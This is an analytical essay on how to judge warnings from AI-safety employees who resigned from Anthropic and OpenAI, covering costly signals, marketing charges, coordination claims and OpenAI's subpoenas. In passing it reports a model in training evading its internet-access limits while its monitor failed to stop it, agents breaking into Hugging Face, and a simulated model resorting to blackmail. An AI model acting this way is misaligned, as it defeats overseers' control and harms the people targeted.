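Some insiders think the response was much too weak. Kagan, a former board member of Effective Ventures quoted in the 2024 post, says she resigned over serious disagreements about how leaders had behaved before and after the collapse. She wrote that some had "warning signs about SBF that they ignored" and were later uninterested in reforms or investigations. According to the post, it was misleading for leaders to present changes to the board as institutional reform, given why she left. Kagan was in dispute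 with her former colleagues, but she had seen more of their decisions than most critics. Publishing more of what Mintz found would be the simplest way to show whether she is right.

### How much do fraud statistics tell us about AI danger?

Some reports about AI would be much like reports of fraud. If a developer told the public its model had passed a safety test and an employee knew it had failed, an investigator could compare the statement with the records. Research on fraud is a fairly good guide to such cases, and it suggests that employees will be among the people most likely to expose the lie, that many who do will suffer for it, and that a reward would help.

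A report that a model is too dangerous to release differs from a report of fraud, because the company may have told the truth and accepted a risk that the employee finds unacceptable. If she puts the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent and the company releases the model without one, this doesn't show that she was wrong, since she thought that was the likely outcome. If the company listens to her and cancels the release, nobody will find out whether it would have caused a disaster. So nobody could calculate what share of such reports were false, or compare the people who made them with the people who exposed Enron.

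It would also be hard to pay people for such warnings. The average SEC award in fiscal 2026 was about $2.4 million, several times the original value of the equity that a typical Anthropic engineer would lose by leaving halfway through her grant. But the SEC pays awards out of the penalties it collects, so it has nothing to pay out when a danger involves no violation of the law. A programme that paid for alarming predictions without waiting for a proven violation would give people a reason to exaggerate.

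Many AI warnings resemble the early complaints about Alameda more than they resemble reports of a typical accounting fraud. The managers who left could not prove a crime or predict what would happen, but they could describe missing records and a leader who resisted basic controls. Someone with access to the accounts could have checked those claims without deciding whether Bankman-Fried would steal anything. Likewise, when an engineer says that her company's safeguards are careless, an investigator can check whether the monitors were running and whether anyone read the alerts, even if the two disagree about the chance of catastrophe.

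## What makes a safety advocate's warning credible?

Few readers of a public warning can find out whether a company's monitors were running, so they have to judge the warning by what the speaker could see, what the speaker gave up to speak, and which claims others could check. Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, who left Anthropic and OpenAI within a month of each other in 2026, differed on all three.

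### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in a thread on X. The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, but only the last four months were at Anthropic. He was well placed to see how quickly models were improving and to hear what his colleagues thought, but testing models for safety was not his job.

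According to Mills's *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Based on the pay figures that Ganz and Koch cite, a typical engineer's first six months of equity would be worth about $120,000 to $160,000 at the grant price. Coxon also gave up the rest of his grant and said he was leaving the industry. His loss was substantial, though Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

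Coxon told Mills that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, its main rival. He did not mention them in the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish translation. The shares probably didn't influence him much, since he accused OpenAI of recklessness too, but he should have told his readers about them.

Several of his claims concern what he saw and heard. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but race anyway because they believe nobody else will behave responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers voice fears in private that they tone down for the press. An investigator could check these claims through confidential interviews, an anonymous staff survey or internal messages.

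Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared that the race would force it to. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises an interview with The Wall Street Journal in which he said he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. These admissions weaken his case against the company but make him more believable, because someone who wanted to damage it would be unlikely to volunteer them.

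His most alarming claims were forecasts. He expects superhuman systems that can hack anything, and he told the Journal that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. The second claim is hard to test despite its date, because he said only that this "could" happen and would not be proved wrong if it didn't.

Anthropic did not comment immediately and does not appear to have answered Coxon directly since, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, did respond. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes posts in which Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. The two agree less closely than it seems, because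 Coxon had written about the end of this decade and Hubinger about the next ten years. Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower progress, published four days after Coxon's thread, is the closest the company's leadership has come to replying.

### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that in three and a half years he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing dangerous models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. This work gave him a much better view of safety decisions than Coxon had. But he trained as a lawyer, so his account of how OpenAI works deserves more weight than his predictions about how future models will behave.

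What he gave up is less clear. He lost a senior job and any unvested equity, but after three and a half years much of his original grant had presumably vested, and OpenAI no longer threatens to cancel vested equity when people criticise it. He had already expressed doubts in public. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* quotes a post from the month before in which he wrote that OpenAI was changing significantly by the day but he did not know whether it was changing fast enough.

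On 3 October The Atlantic published Robinson's essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Its most specific claims, as described in Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, concern safeguards that failed. He wrote that OpenAI improved its security after the Hugging Face break-in, but a model in training later got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. Robinson added that Anthropic had admitted to switching off some of its own safeguards by mistake.

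The companies had already disclosed these failures, so he is a dissenter rather than a whistleblower. He explains the failures by saying that OpenAI sprints from one launch to the next and does not take enough care. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which draws on a Business Insider report, says his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had very little time for larger changes. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could test this by checking how long the team had to evaluate each model and how many of its recommendations were postponed until after the launch. OpenAI would find such figures much harder to dismiss than a complaint about culture.

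Robinson also warned that agents might work non-stop like teams of hostile hackers and disable hospitals, according to Ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*. He thinks a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a nuclear meltdown. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he wants AI companies to have the "layers of redundancy" of a power plant or a busy airport, so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster.

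OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. This doesn't really answer Robinson, because a company can stop in an emergency and still work too fast the rest of the time.

### What a sacrifice tells us

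Economists and biologists call a sacrifice like Coxon's a costly signal. Such a signal is informative about a quality if people who have it are more willing to make the sacrifice than people who lack it. Here the quality is sincerity, meaning that the speaker believes her own warning.

Suppose a reader initially thinks a speaker is as likely to be sincere as insincere. Suppose too that 60 per cent of sincere people and 30 per cent of insincere people would give a warning that required no personal sacrifice. Out of 100 people of each kind, 60 sincere and 30 insincere people would warn, so 60 of the 90 warnings would come from sincere people. Hearing a warning therefore raises the chance that the speaker is sincere from 50 to 67 per cent.

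Suppose there are equal numbers of sincere and insincere people, and that 10 per cent of the sincere people and 1 per cent of the insincere people would give up a fortune to warn. Ten of every 11 such warnings, or about 91 per cent, would then be sincere.

These percentages are invented, but they show that the ratio of sincere to insincere people willing to make the sacrifice matters more than its size. If fame or a book contract made the sacrifice worthwhile for 5 per cent of insincere people, ten of every 15 such warnings would be sincere. That is 67 per cent, the same as for a warning that required no sacrifice. Coxon's account had no followers when he posted, but he had already spoken to The Wall Street Journal, so he must have expected some attention.

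By the same numbers, keeping a job is very weak evidence of insincerity. If 90 per cent of sincere people and 99 per cent of insincere people would refuse to give up a fortune, learning that someone refused lowers the chance that she is sincere only from 50 to 48 per cent. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, but he also said publicly that the company had no plan for one of its most important problems, a statement few employers would welcome.

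### Sincere people can be wrong

Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transport worker, was clearly sincere when he warned that Judgement Day would come on 21 May 2011, as he spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements saying so.

An advocate's sacrifice is evidence that she believes her warning. How strongly her belief supports the warning depends on how much more often people in her position come to hold it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose 80 per cent of a company's staff would become alarmed if a model were dangerous, and 40 per cent would become alarmed even if it were safe, perhaps because worried people tend to apply for such jobs. A reader who had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should raise it to only about 18 per cent on learning that one employee is alarmed, even if she is certainly sincere.

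A colleague with the same access who is not alarmed can matter even more. On the same figures, 20 per cent of staff would stay calm if the model were dangerous and 60 per cent if it were safe. Hearing from one alarmed employee and one calm one would leave the reader's estimate of the danger at about 7 per cent, lower than before hearing from either. This assumes that the two formed their views independently, which colleagues seldom do.

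Coxon's thread contains some evidence of this kind against him. He says there are people at OpenAI who have not taken the risks to heart. They work with similar models and are less worried than he is. He may be right that they haven't thought it through, and their shares give them a reason not to. But they may also have thought about it and disagreed.

Hubinger disagrees with Coxon on a different point. He accepts that the danger is real but thinks it is worth staying at Anthropic. Whether he is right depends largely on what competitors and governments would do if a careful company stopped competing, and neither man learned much about that from working on models.

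The most alarmed employees are the most likely to leave, so neither those who leave nor those who stay represent the whole staff. An anonymous survey that asked everyone at a company for a probability and published the full range of answers would be more informative than a resignation and a reply on X.

### Are the warnings marketing?

The Associated Press notes that some sceptics see talk of danger as a way for AI companies to make their products look all-powerful. A related charge is that the companies are seeking regulatory capture.

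Both charges have some basis. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most responsible of the leading companies, so its warnings also advertise the company. In July 2026, its co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI group signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, they could avoid an expensive race and also make it harder for newcomers to catch up, depending on who wrote the terms.

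Public alarm about AI can also cost a company a lot of money. According to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, Sam Altman told Fortune that listing OpenAI's shares in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of safety concerns. Estimates of what the listing would have raised started at $60 billion. It would be odd for a company to frighten the public to increase sales and then give up that much money because of the resulting fear. But Globes acknowledges that OpenAI may have been planning a delay anyway, and Anthropic went ahead with its own listing plans.

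Zvi Mowshowitz has a good reply to both charges. He writes that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. As evidence, he cites interviews on the subject by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, which mostly spoke to former employees. He argues that if the companies wanted to spread such fears, they would not silence the people who hold them, and worried staff would not have to resign before speaking.

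This argument works well against the idea that Coxon was part of a sales campaign, but less well against the subtler charge that a company wants to control the message. A company benefits when an executive says that AI is dangerous and that his company is the one to trust with it, but not when an engineer says that nobody has a plan. A company trying to control the message would encourage the executive and discourage the engineer, which is roughly what Mowshowitz describes. He also gives no figures for how often staff ask for permission and are refused. Hubinger evidently felt able to speak, as did a second Anthropic employee who publicly agreed with Coxon.

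A better test of an executive's warning is whether his proposals are as drastic as his fears. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* applies this test. Amodei had said that powerful AI might be one or two years away, but he wanted to begin with laws that only required transparency and add stricter ones once there was more evidence. Transformer points out that California took nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT to pass SB 53, a fairly light law of this type. Someone who wanted publicity without costly rules would make the same mild proposals, but so would someone who sincerely feared bad regulation. In September, Amodei went much further and called for slower development, which would also limit his own company.

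The charges don't explain people like Robert O'Callahan either. Mowshowitz also reports his resignation from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. He left because he thought AI was already progressing too fast, and it is hard to see what Google gained from that.

### When a motive matters

Even if every warning were marketing, some might be true. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's central argument that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He adds that the failures grow as systems become more capable, and that after a bad enough failure there may be no chance to try again. Anyone can examine this reasoning, and it would be just as strong or weak if a rival company had paid him to write it.

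A critic would do better to look for a weak step in Robinson's argument. For example, aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, so trial and error can produce the careful industry he admires, provided that people survive the errors. His argument therefore depends on the claim that AI could soon fail irreversibly. To support it, he cites Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, recently joined OpenAI's board, and has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future.

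At that point Robinson is relying on somebody's word, and motives become relevant. When Coxon reports what executives say in private, most readers can't check it. They can only ask whether he was present, whether he has been accurate before, and whether he would gain by making it up. The same questions apply to an OpenAI spokesperson who says the company is careful. If someone proved that Coxon had a hidden financial motive, readers should believe less of what he reports about private conversations, but this would not change whether anyone knows how to control superintelligence.

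### The Stanford Review and Pacing the Frontier

Critics have accused people who resign publicly of taking part in a coordinated effort to turn the public against AI and bring in government regulation. According to Playtech, those accused deny it. The Stanford Review published the most detailed version of the accusation, which rests partly on the origins of Pacing the Frontier.

About 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed Pacing the Frontier, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed what had happened. The Review calls it a demand that the government slow down automated AI development. The passage Insider.gr quotes is milder, saying that industry, government and society may need the option to gain time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down alone.

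Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. The Review links both to effective altruism. Page Hedley of Guidelight used to work at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Encode has taken money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Readers of the letter might well want to know about these connections.

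The Review is less reliable on Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler. It connects him to the movement through a political donation and a past job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. It leaves out that he was an OpenAI safety researcher who had himself resigned with a warning, as Fortune (2025) reported. That history explains much more simply why he would help worried employees write a letter. The Review also says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he is a co-founder and Max Tegmark is its president.

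There was probably some coordination around Coxon's thread. The Journal's interview was well timed, and three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes although he had no followers. One belonged to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and another to Kokotajlo. This suggests that some people knew about the thread in advance. But the Review has no message or document showing that the organisers of the letter recruited Coxon or told him what to say. It also counts METR and Redwood Research's report on the break-in as part of the effort, although OpenAI had asked for that report.

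### Model Republic's analysis

Model Republic, a newsletter about the AI industry, has looked for coordination on the other side. After Coxon's posts, it analysed more than 10,000 tweets from the campaign against safety advocates. In the newsletter's January article *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) compared posts in which more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, attacked a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The posts were suspiciously similar, which he took as a hint of a coordinated and rather careless campaign.

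Shared wording is decent evidence that people are working from the same text. It can't show who wrote the text or whether anyone was paid, since supporters of a cause often copy one another for free. Collecting more tweets doesn't solve this. Researchers who search for attacks on safety advocates will find them whether or not anyone organised a campaign, so they need to compare the results with another online quarrel. Payment records or instructions from an organiser would be much better evidence than more tweets.

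Model Republic also has a stake in the answer. Its publisher, The Midas Project, is a campaign group that monitors technology companies and says it aims to "counter corporate propaganda". Its supporters would therefore welcome evidence of a secret corporate campaign. The group had also been in a legal dispute with OpenAI, one of the companies it writes about.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

That dispute began in 2025, when OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode, The Midas Project and five other nonprofits that had criticised it. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. According to *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch report, OpenAI asked for the groups' communications about Musk and about Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It also asked Encode about its support for SB 53.

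OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that other groups had opposed the restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. These questions are reasonable, because safety groups do not always answer them voluntarily, as ControlAI's undisclosed funding shows, and a defendant may look for evidence that a rival is behind its critics.

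The request about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because a state safety bill had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. A subpoena is also a heavy burden for a small nonprofit, which has to pay a lawyer even if it has nothing to hide. Other groups may decide that criticising OpenAI isn't worth the expense. OpenAI could instead have asked the groups publicly to name their large donors, and drawn attention to any that refused.

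### How advocates can earn trust

Robinson did well to disclose that he had hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to deal with the attention, because nobody could then expose the firm's role as a secret. He said the decision to speak was entirely his own. The coin-jar experiments suggest that disclosure doesn't always help an audience discount what it hears, so an advocate should also give people something they can check.

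A safety advocate's warning is easier to assess if she separates what she saw from what she expects. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but did not specify why he was leaving. He may have seen something important, but a reader can't tell whether he meant a skipped test or a general feeling of unease. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, objected to its plans for advertising and to the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate users. People can look at how the advertisements work and decide whether she was right.

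Advocates also need to correct mistakes that flatter them. Fortune reported in a headline that Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, when he had spent four months there. Mint called Robinson the leader of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, although the same article lists Johannes Heidecke as its head. Neither man seems to have caused the error, but each error makes him sound more authoritative. An opponent who finds such a mistake will use it to cast doubt on everything else the advocate says, so it is better for an ally to point it out first.

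People often exaggerate a result when they retell it. The investor David Sacks has attacked an Anthropic study in which a model resorted to blackmail in a simulation. AllMind's *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* summarises his complaint that the test setup produced the behaviour and that nothing similar had happened in the real world over the previous year. His stakes in AI companies don't make him wrong, and Anthropic had itself said that the scenario was artificial. An advocate misleads her audience if she says that AI blackmails people and doesn't mention the simulation. The Hugging Face break-in is a better example because the agents attacked a real company, but she should add that OpenAI was testing their hacking skills at the time.

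These rules are hardest to apply to one's own side. Someone who thinks that similar posts by a dozen influencers point to an organised campaign should be willing to say the same about three quick reposts of Coxon's thread. Someone who wants ControlAI to name its donors should ask the same of Build American AI. Joshua Achiam, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, managed this in 2025 when he publicly criticised his employer's subpoenas and said that doing so might put his career at risk.
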